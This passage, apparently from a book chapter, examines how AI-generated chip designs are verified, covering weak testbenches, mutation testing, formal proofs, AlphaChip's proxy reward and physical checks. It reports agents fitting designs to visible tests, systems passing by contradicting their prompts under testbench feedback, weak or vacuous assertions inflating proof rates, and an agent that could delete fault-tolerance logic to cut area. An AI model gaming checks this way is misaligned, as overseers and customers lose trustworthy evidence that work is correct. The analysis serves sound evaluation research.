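When p is 0.001 and n is 100, the chance of missing the fault is about 90%. *VeriReason*'s training testbenches had at least 100 sets of inputs, so they could be this small. A 95% chance of catching the fault takes about 3,000 tests, and a fault ten times rarer takes ten times as many. An adder for two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs. If it fails on only one of them, a simulator that tried a billion inputs a second could take 585 years to find it.

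Most circuits also have memory, so their outputs depend on earlier inputs. An 8-bit counter that wraps incorrectly after 255 works correctly for the first 255 clock ticks after a reset, so it will pass any number of tests shorter than that. Engineers therefore aim many tests at boundaries like this one instead of relying on chance to reach them.

Repeated attempts make a test weaker. A circuit that is wrong on 3% of inputs passes 100 random tests only about 5% of the time. But if a model submits 50 such circuits, each with a different fault, there is a 91% chance that at least one will pass, and a training loop or search will keep that one.

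### Testing the testbench

Engineers usually judge a testbench by its coverage. While the tests run, the simulator records which lines of RTL they executed, which branches they took and which signals switched between 0 and 1. Low coverage proves that the tests never reached part of the circuit. But high coverage does not prove that the circuit is correct, because a testbench can exercise every line without checking a single output. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) notes that no single coverage measure can show that testing is complete.

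Testbenches that people wrote for real chips can exercise too little of the design and check too little of its behaviour. *NotSoTiny* (Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues, 2025) studied designs from Tiny Tapeout, an educational programme that manufactures many small circuits on shared chips. The median testbench covered about 67% of its design and contained one explicit check. When language models rewrote a missing module, 95–97% of the code that compiled also passed the project's tests, so the tests rejected almost no code that a syntax check would have accepted.

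Mutation testing measures how well a testbench detects faults. Software makes many copies of a correct design, each with one small error, such as a reversed comparison, an inverted output or a reset that responds to the wrong signal level. The testbench should reject every faulty copy, or mutant, and the share it rejects is its kill rate. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) applied this method to RTLLM, a popular benchmark for models that write Verilog. Of its 50 designs, 46 passed their own tests in Bhadra's set-up and could be audited.

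The median kill rate was 74.0%, and 33 of the 46 testbenches fell below Bhadra's threshold of 95%. Together, the testbenches caught 56.8% of the 775 mutants. Three testbenches caught none of their mutants, although one of them, for an 8-bit adder, was tested on only one mutant, an adder with an inverted sum. The testbenches for the largest designs were the weakest. Among the third of designs with the most mutants, the median kill rate was 61.4%, compared with 100% among the third with the fewest.

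A testbench with no gaps can still have a kill rate below 100%, because some mutants behave exactly like the original. If a circuit outputs the larger of two numbers, changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" makes no difference, and no test could detect it. Judging which mutants are equivalent is risky. Bhadra excluded 72 mutants from the audit of GateTruth's own test suite after reasoning that they were equivalent to the originals. When Bhadra later ran them, the testbenches caught 36, so the reasoning was wrong for at least half.

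Bhadra first reported that all 60 of GateTruth's main testbenches met the 95% threshold. The number fell to 46 when Bhadra removed the exclusions and stopped counting mutants that failed to compile or that only a proof tool had caught. Bhadra had revised ten testbenches specifically to reach the threshold, and seven of those missed it under the new count. The kill rate had become a target, and it had risen partly for reasons unrelated to what it was meant to measure, as had the scores in earlier sections.

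Mutants also resemble small coding slips more than misunderstandings of the specification. Kong, Abdelwahab and colleagues (2026), in *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs*, argue that when language models fail at hardware design, it is mostly because they misread the specification. Such a model may write a consistent circuit for the wrong task, and a testbench that catches every inverted comparison could still miss that error. Mutation testing also needs a correct design to start from. Bhadra could not audit CVDP, Nvidia's set of 783 hardware problems, because Nvidia withholds the solutions to keep them out of training data.

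### An agent that reads its own test results

Nvidia researchers used CVDP and three other benchmarks to find out how far an agent could get by trial and error. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (Yu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes their system, HORIZON, in which an agent running on GPT-5.3 edits the design files and runs the benchmark's own tests. It reads the simulator's messages and the record of each failure, then tries again. The system saves a version when it passes, and nobody intervenes between attempts.

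After the first round, 47.8% of the tasks passed. This does not measure the model's ability to answer in one attempt, because the agent could leave debugging for later rounds. By the end, HORIZON had reached 100% on every set of tasks. The 100% for ChipBench includes one task that never passed, which Yu and colleagues counted as solved because they traced the failure to a mismatch between its specification and its tests. The slowest set, completing partly written RTL, began at 3.2% and took 82 rounds.

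They warn against reading too much into the 100%, because an agent that sees every failure can shape its circuit around the particular tests. A pass may then mean only that the circuit "satisfies the visible harness under the exposed traces". They could not measure how many of their designs had this fault with these benchmarks, because the same tests guided the repairs and decided the final score. The experiment shows that feedback can help an agent pass the tests on almost any of these tasks, but it does not show how many of the circuits are correct.

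HORIZON also shows an agent that stops improving its work once it meets the stated goal. In one set of tasks, the agent wrote test inputs for existing circuits, and average coverage was 97.9% when the last task passed. The system was built to stop work on each circuit as soon as the benchmark accepted it, so the remaining gap reflects the stopping rule and is very weak evidence of what the agent could have done.

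Hiding the test results would prevent this kind of fitting, but the agent needs them to make repairs, just as human engineers rely on logs and failure records. Yu and colleagues therefore propose giving the agent detailed feedback from one set of checks while it works and basing the final score on a separate set it never sees. The held-out set could include random tests, a reference model written by someone else, a formal proof or a different simulator configuration. Software researchers already do something similar with SWE-bench, where an agent repairs real programs and the scoring tests run only after it submits its answer. The agent also must not learn during repair whether it passed the held-out checks, because it could then fit its design to them too.

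This separation can fail for simple reasons. GateTruth gives each task a short public test and a hidden set of scoring inputs. In its agent tasks, the file-reading tool was supposed to open only the design directory, so that agents could not read the testbench. Bhadra later found that the software had not enforced this restriction during the published runs.

Results on harder benchmarks are worse than HORIZON's. The best agent scored 16.6% on the evaluation that Nvidia and ChipAgents released in October 2026, The Information reported. ChipAgents' chief executive, William Wang, said it was harder than existing benchmarks because it covers the complete chip-design process, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：英伟达、ChipAgents推出AI芯片设计评测*, a Chinese news summary. In Wong's benchmark, where independent software also checks the finished layout, a quarter of the digital designs qualified.

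The gap between 100% and 16.6% doesn't measure how much HORIZON's agent had fitted its tests, because the tasks, models and conditions all differed. Part of the gap comes from older benchmarks that have become too easy. *BEHAVE* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra wrote correct RTL for 95.7–99.4% of the problems in three existing sets and for 85.0% in a newer one. To measure fitting directly, someone would need problems where the answer that passes the tests differs from the right one.

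### When the prompt and the testbench disagree

In *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement*, Li, Mandell and Pan (2026) checked 236 problems from three benchmarks and found 26 with defects that affect whether a circuit passes. In nine of these, the testbench checks for different behaviour from what the prompt specifies, so a system can pass only by departing from its instructions.

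Li and colleagues ran several systems on these problems, using two Google models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. Some systems received feedback from the benchmark's testbench and others did not. They ran MAGE, a team of cooperating agents that debugs its circuits with tests, both with and without this feedback. ACE-RTL alternates between writing a circuit and criticising it. Li and colleagues' own system, stepwise refinement, first turns the prompt into a formal contract and then proves that its circuit satisfies the contract.

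| System | Feedback from the benchmark's testbench | Contradictory problems passed, of 9 (Flash / Argon) | Sound problems passed, of 210 (Flash / Argon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model, one attempt | No | 0 / 1 | 198 / 200 |
| MAGE | No | 0 / 1 | 203 / 202 |
| Stepwise refinement | No | 0 / 0 | 202 / 201 |
| MAGE | Yes | 6 / 8 | 209 / 210 |
| ACE-RTL | Yes | 4 / 8 | 209 / 210 |
| Stepwise refinement | No, but the prompts described what the testbench required | 6 / 6 | 205 / 204 |

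MAGE gives the cleanest comparison because the same system ran with and without the feedback. On the sound problems, feedback raised its pass rate from about 97% to nearly 100%. On the contradictory problems, its passes rose from almost none to six of nine with Flash and eight of nine with Argon, and the extra passes came from circuits that contradicted the prompt. The feedback probably also helped MAGE fix real mistakes on the sound problems, but a pass rate does not distinguish those fixes from circuits that pass by contradicting the prompt.

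Argon passed more of the nine problems than Flash, but nine are too few to show that a stronger model departs from its prompt more readily. The passes also do not show an intention to cheat. An engineer who noticed that the prompt and the tests contradicted each other would ask the customer which was right, and might well be told to follow the tests. A benchmark that records only pass or fail gives no credit for asking. A training loop with the same scoring would reward a system for abandoning the written request whenever the tests contradict it.

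Formal proof can protect a circuit from gaps in the tests, but it can't correct a mistaken contract. For the last row of the table, Li and colleagues rewrote the prompts to include whatever the testbench required, even where this overrode the original request. Their system then proved its circuits correct against the new contracts and passed six of the nine.

### Comparing a circuit with a trusted one

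Formal equivalence checking replaces test inputs with a proof. The tool joins the new circuit and a golden reference into one larger circuit, called a miter, which feeds both the same inputs and compares their outputs bit by bit. A SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, then looks for an input on which the outputs differ. If it finds one, the engineer has a failing case to debug, and if it proves that none exists, the circuits match on every input. For the 32-bit adder, such a proof covers all 1.8 × 10^19 cases without simulating them.

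Circuits with memory need a longer argument, because they might agree at first and diverge later. Ghorab and colleagues used induction. Their tool first checks that the two circuits agree after a reset, then that if they have agreed so far, they will agree on the next clock tick, whatever the inputs. The researchers describe their proofs as bounded at 30 cycles and acknowledge that the proofs could miss a difference that takes a longer sequence of events to appear. Their method also assumes that both circuits start from comparable states.

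This check gave a very different result from the Tiny Tapeout testbenches. The best of 11 models wrote code that compiled for 86.8% of the tasks but proved equivalent to the original for only 23.4%. Li and colleagues cite a similar finding for RTLLM, where 44.2% of generated designs that passed every test failed formal verification. The 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 23.4% figure is weak evidence about current models, but the testbenches are weak regardless of which model wrote the code.

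The 23.4% may also understate how many of the modules would have worked. The models had no written specification and had to infer what the missing module did from the rest of the design. A module that behaved differently only on inputs the rest of the chip never sends would probably still fail the check. The proof tool also has limits. Before testing any model, Ghorab and colleagues compared each original design with itself and kept only the 1,114 of 3,062 tasks where their script succeeded. An engineer might have gotten the script to work on more tasks by adjusting it for each design, but a training loop that has to score thousands of different circuits can't rely on that.

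Equivalence checking assumes that the reference is right. Bhadra found that the reference divider in the RTLLM benchmark fails the benchmark's tests and does not return 1 when it divides 123 by 123. Even a perfect proof tool would reject a correct divider because it does not match this reference. The same problem arises when a language model wrote the reference circuits in a training set, because a reward for proven equivalence would then encourage copying that model's mistakes.

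The method suits optimisation best because the original circuit can serve as the reference when an agent makes it smaller or faster, as in the work on the XuanTie C910 processor. Some of GateTruth's agent tasks include a check of this kind, which uses induction over 20 cycles. One task, to reduce a circuit's area, lacks the check, so only the hidden tests would catch an agent that saved area by deleting logic.

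Equivalence checking compares a circuit with a trusted reference, which often doesn't exist for a new design. The reference is a finished circuit built for the same request, which is almost exactly what a human demonstration would be. Equivalence checking therefore still requires an example, although it makes far better use of one than imitation does because it accepts any circuit with the right behaviour, however different its structure.

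### Proving individual properties

Without a reference, engineers can write assertions, which are precise statements about how a circuit must behave. An assertion might require that whenever a request signal goes high, a grant signal follows within three clock ticks. A proof tool then tries to prove that the circuit can never violate the assertion.

The simplest method, bounded model checking, examines every possible sequence of inputs up to a fixed number of cycles after reset. If it finds no violation, one could still occur in a later cycle. A check to a depth of 30 cycles would miss the fault in the 8-bit counter from the start of this section, because the counter first goes wrong on tick 256.

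A method called k-induction can cover any number of cycles. It requires two facts:

1. The property holds for the first k cycles after a reset.
2. Whenever the property has held for k cycles in a row, it also holds in the next one.

A 3-bit counter that runs from 0 to 5 and then returns to 0 never reads 7, but induction with k = 1 fails to prove this. The tool checks what follows every value other than 7, including 6, which would be followed by 7. The counter never reaches 6, but the tool has no information about which values are reachable. With k = 2 the proof succeeds, because the tool checks what follows two consecutive readings, and the second can't be 6 when no value leads to 6. A failed induction therefore doesn't prove that a circuit is faulty, and a reward that treats it as a failure will sometimes penalise correct work.

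A proof can also succeed without establishing anything about the grant logic. The rule about requests and grants holds automatically if no request ever arrives, which can happen because a bug keeps the request signal at 0 or because the engineer has told the tool to assume inputs that rule out requests. Engineers call such a proof vacuous. To detect it, they add a cover check, which requires the tool to find at least one run in which a request arrives.

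Tran (2026), in *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification*, ran into several of these problems while building a system in which GPT-4o writes properties from a specification and then repairs a faulty circuit until the proofs succeed. A circuit counted as repaired only if every assertion was proved by induction and every condition passed its cover check. Tran planted one bug in each of six designs, and the system reliably repaired only one of them, a small arithmetic unit that computed AND instead of OR. GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, so the repair rate is weak evidence of what current systems can do, but the tools caused some of the other failures.

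The system fixed the bug in an 8-bit counter and proved every assertion, but the run still counted as a failure. The cover check required the counter to wrap around, which takes at least 256 cycles. The tool's default depth was much shorter, so it reported sound proofs as vacuous.

A fault in the other direction, which let faulty circuits pass, was more dangerous. Engineers often keep assertions in a separate file and attach them to the design with the SystemVerilog command "bind". The version of Yosys that Tran used, a free tool that prepares designs for proof, discarded the attached assertions without warning. The next program then had nothing to prove and reported a pass. Tran confirmed this with a circuit known to be faulty, which passed when the assertions were attached with "bind" and failed when the same assertions were written in the design file. A training loop that used "bind" with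 this version of Yosys would have given every circuit full reward. The remedy is to run the checker on a design it should reject, as Bhadra did to guard against an empty testbench.

### When a model writes both the circuit and the properties

Companies have good reason to let a model write assertions. Zheng and colleagues report that verification accounts for 60–70% of the cost and time of developing a chip, and that large projects employ more verification engineers than designers at their peak. But if a model misunderstands the request and then writes both the circuit and the assertions, the assertions will match the circuit and won't reveal the mistake.

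Suppose a specification asks for an eight-place queue with a signal that shows when it is full. A model miscounts and designs the signal to go high at seven items, then writes an assertion that the signal is high exactly when the queue holds seven items. The proof succeeds for every input and every cycle, and the cover check passes, but the queue does not meet the specification.

Whether the model sees the RTL first affects this risk. According to Zheng and colleagues, a model that sees the finished RTL can name the right signals and clock ticks in its assertions, but it may turn the circuit's errors into requirements. A model that works only from the specification avoids copying those errors but has more trouble matching the specification's words to actual signals. *DVBench* (2026) requires agents to build a complete test environment for each of 95 designs without seeing the RTL. Failures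 often began in planning, when the agent did not list all the features that needed testing, so the later tests left them out too.

A reference model can lose its independence in the same way. *ChipMATE*, an earlier system, checks its circuits against a Python model of the same hardware. *BEHAVE* points out that a Python model that follows the RTL cycle by cycle may carry over the RTL's control logic. The comparison then catches translation errors but misses any errors that both versions contain.

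Using a second model to write the assertions helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Kong and colleagues describe a circuit from the RTLLM benchmark that must signal the end of each pulse on its input. The specification includes an example in which the output goes high during the last cycle of the pulse. Both models they tested produced circuits that raised the output too late, which Kong and colleagues attribute to the same misreading. However, Li and colleagues list this problem as ambiguous. If they are right, both models may have chosen a reasonable reading that the testbench rejects. In either case, agreement between the two models would have been poor evidence that the circuit was what the customer wanted.

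Kong and colleagues' system tries to catch misreadings of the specification before it writes any Verilog. It records when and how each signal should change, quotes the sentence from the specification that justifies each rule, and checks this record for gaps and conflicts. The system passed 94.0% of RTLLM, but many of RTLLM's testbenches missed a large share of Bhadra's mutants, so the result is stronger evidence that the circuits are nearly correct than that they are fully correct.

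During training, a model can also raise its proof rate by asserting less. Zheng and colleagues warn that selecting assertions mainly for success in the proof tool can favour ones that are weak, vacuous or irrelevant. For example, every counter, even a broken one, satisfies the assertion that its value never exceeds the largest number it can store. Some systems therefore apply mutation testing to the assertions, planting faults in the circuit and checking that at least one assertion fails. This would expose the counter assertion but not the seven-place queue, because assertions that match an incorrect circuit will fail when faults are added to it, just as correct assertions would for a correct circuit.

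Li and colleagues give an example of how easily a contract can be too weak. Their circuit finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated subtraction, and the contract requires the greatest common divisor of the two stored numbers to stay the same throughout. A circuit that never changed either number would meet this requirement without ever producing an answer, so they added a separate requirement that the sum of the numbers must fall until the two are equal. The language model's first version of this requirement had the sum falling on every tick, which is impossible to meet because nothing should change once the numbers match. The proof tool detected that conflict, but someone had to notice that the contract was incomplete without a requirement on the sum.

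In Li and colleagues' system, a language model translates each contract back into ordinary language and compares it with the original request. They still rely on an engineer to confirm that the contract is right, so they designed contracts to be short, with each clause linked to the requirement behind it. To show the engineer where a request is unclear, they had the system produce five different circuits for each problem, all of which satisfied the contract. On the ambiguous problems, at least two of the five behaved differently, so the engineer can ask the customer to choose between two specific circuits.

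## From a design that passes to a device that works

A circuit that passes every test and proof described so far is still only RTL code. Software has to turn that code into gates and wires, a factory has to make the chip, and the chip has to keep working for years in conditions its designers may not have foreseen. Each of these steps can expose faults that no earlier check could have detected. The later steps are also slower and more expensive, so models are trained almost entirely on feedback from the early ones.

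### What each stage adds

Synthesis gives a circuit its first physical properties, because the gates it selects have known delays, areas and power use. The slowest chain of gates between two storage elements limits the clock speed. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an AI agent from the startup Verkor that took a small processor from a written request to a finished layout in 12 hours. A single line of Verilog can describe a deep multiplier, but the agent at one point reasoned, as a programmer might, that fewer dependent lines would shorten the slowest chain. It corrected its mistakes of this kind when it read the timing reports from the design tools.

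Placement and routing add wire delay, which depends on where everything sits. Verkor's agent revised its design again after seeing the timing of the finished layout. The processor reached 1.48 GHz, a little short of the 1.6 GHz in the agent's instructions.

| Stage | What it can reveal for the first time | Rough time to get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Number of gates, first estimate of speed | Minutes to hours |
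| Placement and routing | Wire delays, areas too crowded to wire | Hours to days |
| Analysis across conditions | Failures in heat, in cold, at low voltage or with slow transistors | Hours to days |
| Running on a reconfigurable chip | Faults that need long runs or real software to appear | Minutes to days |
| Fabrication | Defects, real power use and heat, errors in the models | Months |
| Use | Wear, attacks, situations nobody planned for | Years |

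An early estimate can look like the later measurement it stands in for. The textbook chapter *What the Architect Owns* gives the example of a processor with a 3-watt power limit. A quick estimate of its average power is no evidence that the chip can run for long periods without overheating.

Krishna and colleagues estimate that a leading-edge chip costs well over $400 million and takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months. A later paper, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), estimates that for a 2-nanometre process, the masks alone, the patterned plates that print a chip's layers, cost more than $30 million. Unlike a software company, which can fix a bug with an update, a chip company may have to buy new masks.

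Small designs can share a production run with others, which makes them much cheaper to manufacture. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person directing AI agents took a formally verified design to tape-out on a shared run within five weeks. Tape-out means sending the finished layout to the factory, so it comes before anyone knows whether the chip works. According to a paper by the startup Architect Labs, translated into Chinese in 凤凰网's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026), only 14% of chip projects succeed with their first silicon, the lowest share in nearly two decades. The companies behind these projects had strong reasons to check their designs thoroughly beforehand.

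### AlphaChip and the distance between a proxy and a chip

The longest argument about a design score that stands far from the final goal concerns AlphaChip, Google's system for arranging the parts of a chip. Mirhoseini, Goldie, Yazgan and colleagues introduced the method in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), published in Nature. The task is to position a circuit's macros, which are large components such as memories, before other software fits the many small gates around them. An agent trained by reinforcement learning places the macros one at a time on a grid. A simpler program then spreads out the small gates in clusters, and only at that point does the agent receive a reward:

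reward = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density)

The software estimates the wire length of a connection by adding the width and height of the smallest rectangle around all the connected pins. For pins at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4), the estimate is 3 + 4 = 7. Congestion compares the wiring needed in the busiest parts of the grid with the space available there, and density measures how full the fullest parts are. People choose the weights λ and γ. Commercial tools can take hours to work out the speed and power of one layout, which is too slow for training that needs many thousands of attempts.

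The reward has no term for timing or power. Shorter wires usually improve both, but the clock speed depends on the slowest path, and the reward weights all wires equally. Suppose a new layout shortens 200 wires that don't limit the clock speed by 0.01 mm each and lengthens one wire on the slowest path by 1 mm. Total wire length falls by 1 mm, so the reward rises even though the chip gets slower.

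Mirhoseini and colleagues went beyond the proxy by running commercial tools on layouts for five blocks of the TPU, Google's machine-learning processor. They reported that the agent's layouts matched or beat those of human experts on the main measures. The agent needed less than six hours per layout. But the blocks are confidential, so outsiders could not repeat the comparison.

In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California San Diego tried to reproduce the method on public designs. They ranked a set of layouts for one open processor by Google's proxy and then by the results of the full design tools, including timing and power. They compared the rankings using Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of layouts and 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. The correlations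 were poor, so a better proxy score did not reliably mean a better chip. They also found that simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, often matched or beat the agent. This finding is about how well the agent optimises, so it would matter even if the proxy were perfect.

Google's reply, *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), objected that Cheng and colleagues had not pretrained the agent on other circuits, had given it far less computing power and had used older manufacturing processes than Google's. It also disputed the correlation study, which covered a small number of layouts of a single design and excluded those with a poor proxy score. Even then, most of the correlations were weakly positive. The reply added that Google had used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of the TPU.

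Both sides may be right about the correlation. Removing the bad layouts from a sample usually lowers it, because a score can separate bad layouts from decent ones and still be nearly useless for ranking the decent ones. But a good optimiser soon stops producing bad layouts, and then only the weaker correlation matters. The production record shows that AlphaChip's layouts were good enough to manufacture, but it can't show that the reward led to better chips than another method would have, since chip teams run the full tools on any layout before tape-out and can reject or repair it.

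Kahng's group has since addressed some of the objections. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2025) adds pretraining, a more modern public process and a stronger version of simulated annealing, and still finds no general advantage for AlphaChip over the alternatives. Google's original blocks remain private, so these tests neither confirm nor refute its claim about them.

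### One design for 45 conditions

The transistors on one wafer may switch faster than those on the next, the supply voltage drifts, and a chip in a car may have to start at −40 °C. Engineers therefore check a design at many combinations of manufacturing process, voltage and temperature (PVT). *PVTSizing 2.0* (Kong, Song and colleagues, 2026) used 45 combinations for most of its test circuits: three voltages, three temperatures and five kinds of transistor variation. Chips use two complementary types of transistor, and the five kinds are both typical, both fast, both slow, and the two cases where one type is fast and the other slow.

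Their program chooses component sizes for a fixed analog circuit. For each requirement, it calculates a margin that is zero or positive if the circuit meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. The score under one condition is

score = 0.2 if every margin is at least 0; otherwise, the sum of the negative margins

A design that passes comfortably scores the same as one that barely passes. This scoring doesn't push the optimiser towards extreme values, where simulator errors do the most damage, but it also doesn't reward spare margin.

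Scoring designs only under typical conditions would miss some failures and also make failures more likely. Suppose an optimiser minimises an amplifier's power while keeping its gain at 70 decibels or more at room temperature and normal voltage. Spare gain tends to use more power, so the optimiser returns a design with almost exactly 70 decibels, which fails under any condition that lowers the gain. An experienced designer would have left some margin. Fixes for different conditions can also conflict. In one example from Kong and colleagues, enlarging a capacitor reduced noise under one condition but worsened a peak in the output under another. A search can find a passing design for each condition but none that passes under all of them.

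In all 40 of its runs, across four circuits, PVTSizing 2.0 found a design that passed under every condition. Five optimisers in Virtuoso, a leading commercial package, succeeded in 20 to 23 of 40 runs. Kong and colleagues do not report how many designs passed under typical conditions but failed under others. A full check takes 45 simulations instead of one, but the program reduces the total by concentrating on the conditions where designs are failing. On one amplifier, a successful run used about 1,050 simulations, as many as full checks of 23 designs would need.

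Published speeds for AI-made circuits don't always allow for this variation. Krishna and colleagues report that an encryption circuit designed by the newer version of Verkor's agent runs at 3.2 GHz, but that figure assumes typical transistors, and a chip with slower ones would have a lower maximum speed. Transistors also slow down after years of heat and voltage, so a path that only just meets its deadline in a new chip may miss it later. Thompson's evolved circuit, which was reliable only within a 10 °C range, is an extreme case of a design fitted to its test conditions.

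### Faults that need a long run

Engineers can test a digital design before fabrication on an FPGA, a chip they can reconfigure to behave like the new circuit. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, Itoh and Kadomoto (2026) had AI agents with access to an FPGA develop a processor under human supervision.

In one case, the agents added more advanced branch prediction, which guesses what a program will do next. The new version was faster over 10 iterations of CoreMark, a standard benchmark. Over 8,000 iterations on the FPGA, it needed 9.98% more clock cycles than the old version, so the agent rejected it.

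An iteration-by-iteration simulation then showed that the new version used 2.62% fewer cycles up to iteration 237 and about 10% more from iteration 238 on. The cause was a different predictor, which guesses whether a memory read must wait for earlier writes. After one bad guess, it stored a setting that made the read wait. A waiting read could not cause the kind of error that retrains the predictor, so the setting never changed. The fix was to avoid storing a setting the predictor could not recover from.

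Even a longer test of 250 iterations would have favoured the worse processor because, from these figures, the early savings would have outweighed the later losses until about iteration 300.

The simulator was accurate here, since a full-length simulation gave the same cycle count as the board, but it finished more than three hours later. For the final processor, a full CoreMark run took 24.5 minutes on the FPGA board, including the time to configure it, and 3.91 hours in simulation. In the records for three changes that Itoh and Kadomoto adopted, the agents simulated 27 candidates, implemented 6 for the FPGA and ran only 2 on the board.

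Architect Labs also tested its AI accelerator, Redwood, on an FPGA. Two human architects wrote the specification, and an AI system produced the RTL, tests, proofs and firmware in under two weeks. The company reports that every module reached at least 95% coverage, that no defects appeared between simulation and the FPGA, and that a small version runs language models on the FPGA at 250 MHz. Running real software is good evidence that the logic works, and better than the coverage figure.

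Redwood's headline comparison with Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano is much less certain. The company says Redwood would have 1.75 times the throughput with about 47% less power. Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*, points out that Nvidia's figures are measurements, while Redwood's are projections for a Samsung process in which nobody has made the chip. Peddie (2026), in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls the project "a prototype and a projection". Verkor's processor is at an even earlier stage. Its layout uses ASAP7, a research model of a 7-nanometre process that no factory offers, so its speed figure comes entirely from software.

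### When the chip exists

OpenAI has gone further, with a chip called Jalapeño that runs trained language models. *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's models improved circuits in the manufactured chip, and that the same approach produced significant gains on AMD hardware. The company's engineers had already measured the finished chip, and *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that it did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as OpenAI's comparison systems on three publicly available language models. The same report credits AI with optimising the arithmetic circuits, which let the team fit more computing power onto the chip.

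Outside analysts took part in these tests. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, write that OpenAI invited them to its laboratories to benchmark the chip with their own test suite. A working chip is far stronger evidence than a simulation, because a serious mistake in an arithmetic circuit would probably have shown up in the language models' answers. But these measurements cover the whole system, including its memory, network and software, so they don't isolate how much the AI-optimised circuits contributed. They also have no bearing on the gains with AMD.

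The power comparison also depends on OpenAI's choice to divide each chip's output by its published power rating. Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts but drew no more than 550 watts in the tests. Using measured power instead could make Jalapeño look better or worse, depending on how far the rival chips stay below their own ratings.

In August 2026 OpenAI was still qualifying the Jalapeño chip for production and planned to start using it by the end of the year. Qualification tests for faults that a benchmark of a few chips can miss, such as early wear and variation between units. Nobody can yet know how the chip will behave after several years in a data centre.

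### Requirements that nobody wrote down

A chip can work correctly and still disappoint if the request left something out. Verkor's agent worked from a 219-word document, one line of which limited the processor to an average of 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. Krishna and colleagues found that without that line, the agent sometimes produced a processor that was much slower at branches and at passing results from one instruction to the next. Such a processor could still have run every program correctly and matched the reference simulator. The document already included an instruction to maximise the CoreMark score, so a general instruction to be fast was not enough. When the agent had a specific limit to meet, it added a cycle counter to its testbench and used it to check its own work.

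Security is harder to measure than speed because it concerns what an attacker might do, not what a normal user needs. In the request for Verkor's encryption circuit, only throughput mattered. The agent checked the circuit's output against standard examples and about 100,000 random inputs. But attackers have long known how to recover an encryption key from small changes in a chip's power use, so a circuit can encrypt every block correctly and still leak its key. Neither the request nor the checks that Krishna and colleagues describe covered this kind of attack.

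Access control has a similar gap. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) examines the part of NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source AI accelerator, that receives requests to change its settings, with the aim of catching unauthorised requests before they affect the rest of the chip. A test suite of only legitimate requests can't show whether the circuit blocks unauthorised ones, and a proof tool can't supply the rule for who is authorised, because a person has to decide that. The survey lists reliable reference answers and evaluation criteria among the open research problems.

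A design can end up unable to fail safely because the customer asked for something simple. The instructions for another of Verkor's designs, an accelerator called VerTQ, excluded any error-handling logic. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but Krishna and colleagues also describe VerTQ as suited to cars, drones and robots. A car maker that reused the block would need to know that it was never designed to report invalid data or numbers too large to represent.

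Optimisation can also remove existing safety features. In equipment that must tolerate faults, designers sometimes build three copies of a circuit and take a majority vote, so that one damaged copy can't change the result. In a simulation without damage, all three copies always agree. An agent told to reduce area could delete two of them and the voting logic, saving about two-thirds of the area, and the smaller design would pass formal equivalence checking. To protect the extra copies, the engineer has to add a test that deliberately damages one copy and requires the output to stay correct.

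Features that make a chip easier to repair face the same pressure. Designers add ports for reading internal signals, settings that switch off a faulty unit, and spare gates that let them fix a small bug by changing only some of the masks. These take up space and do nothing in a design that works. Readable code also makes repair easier, since an engineer may have to find a fault years after the agent wrote the code. None of the scores in the preceding sections measures whether an engineer could do so.

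People can turn many of these requirements into tests once they have thought of them. Krishna and colleagues expect experienced architects to remain critical for guiding systems like theirs, partly because requests have to be so precise. A person has to know what a good processor needs to notice that a line is missing from a 219-word document, and few people have that knowledge.

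## Imitation, preference learning and expert review when few people can judge

Conventional alignment methods depend on the kind of knowledge an experienced architect uses to notice a missing requirement. Some methods need more of this knowledge than others, and for some, a design tool can supply part of it in place of an expert.

| Technique | What people have to supply | What design work offers |
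|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Good designs, each paired with the request it answers | Few such pairs, many of them written by other models |
| Preference comparisons | Many choices between two designs | Little expert time, but simulators can rank designs on what they measure |
| Review of intermediate steps | A verdict on each decision | Proof tools and quick simulations for some of the steps |
| Written principles | Rules, and checks that a model applies them properly | Many precise rules that ordinary software can enforce |
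| Model critics | Evidence that the critic finds real faults | Simulations that measure whether its advice helped |
| Debate between models | A judge who can follow the argument | Failing inputs that settle some disputes |
| Weak supervision of a stronger model | Labels whose errors don't follow a pattern | Cheap labels, and simulators to check the result |

### Imitation and the range of its examples

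AaLLM, the analog design system of Habib and colleagues, includes a model that learned from existing circuits how components connect. The researchers trained it by hiding parts of these circuits and having it fill them in. At first they hid only the connections between known components, and later they hid the component types as well.

The model is reliable only for requests that resemble its training data, so another program adjusts each request first. It finds where the customer's limits overlap with the range in the training data and aims for the middle of the overlap. If the training circuits had gains of 40 to 80 decibels and the customer wanted at least 70, the program would aim for 75. If the customer wanted at least 90, it would aim for 80 and issue a warning.

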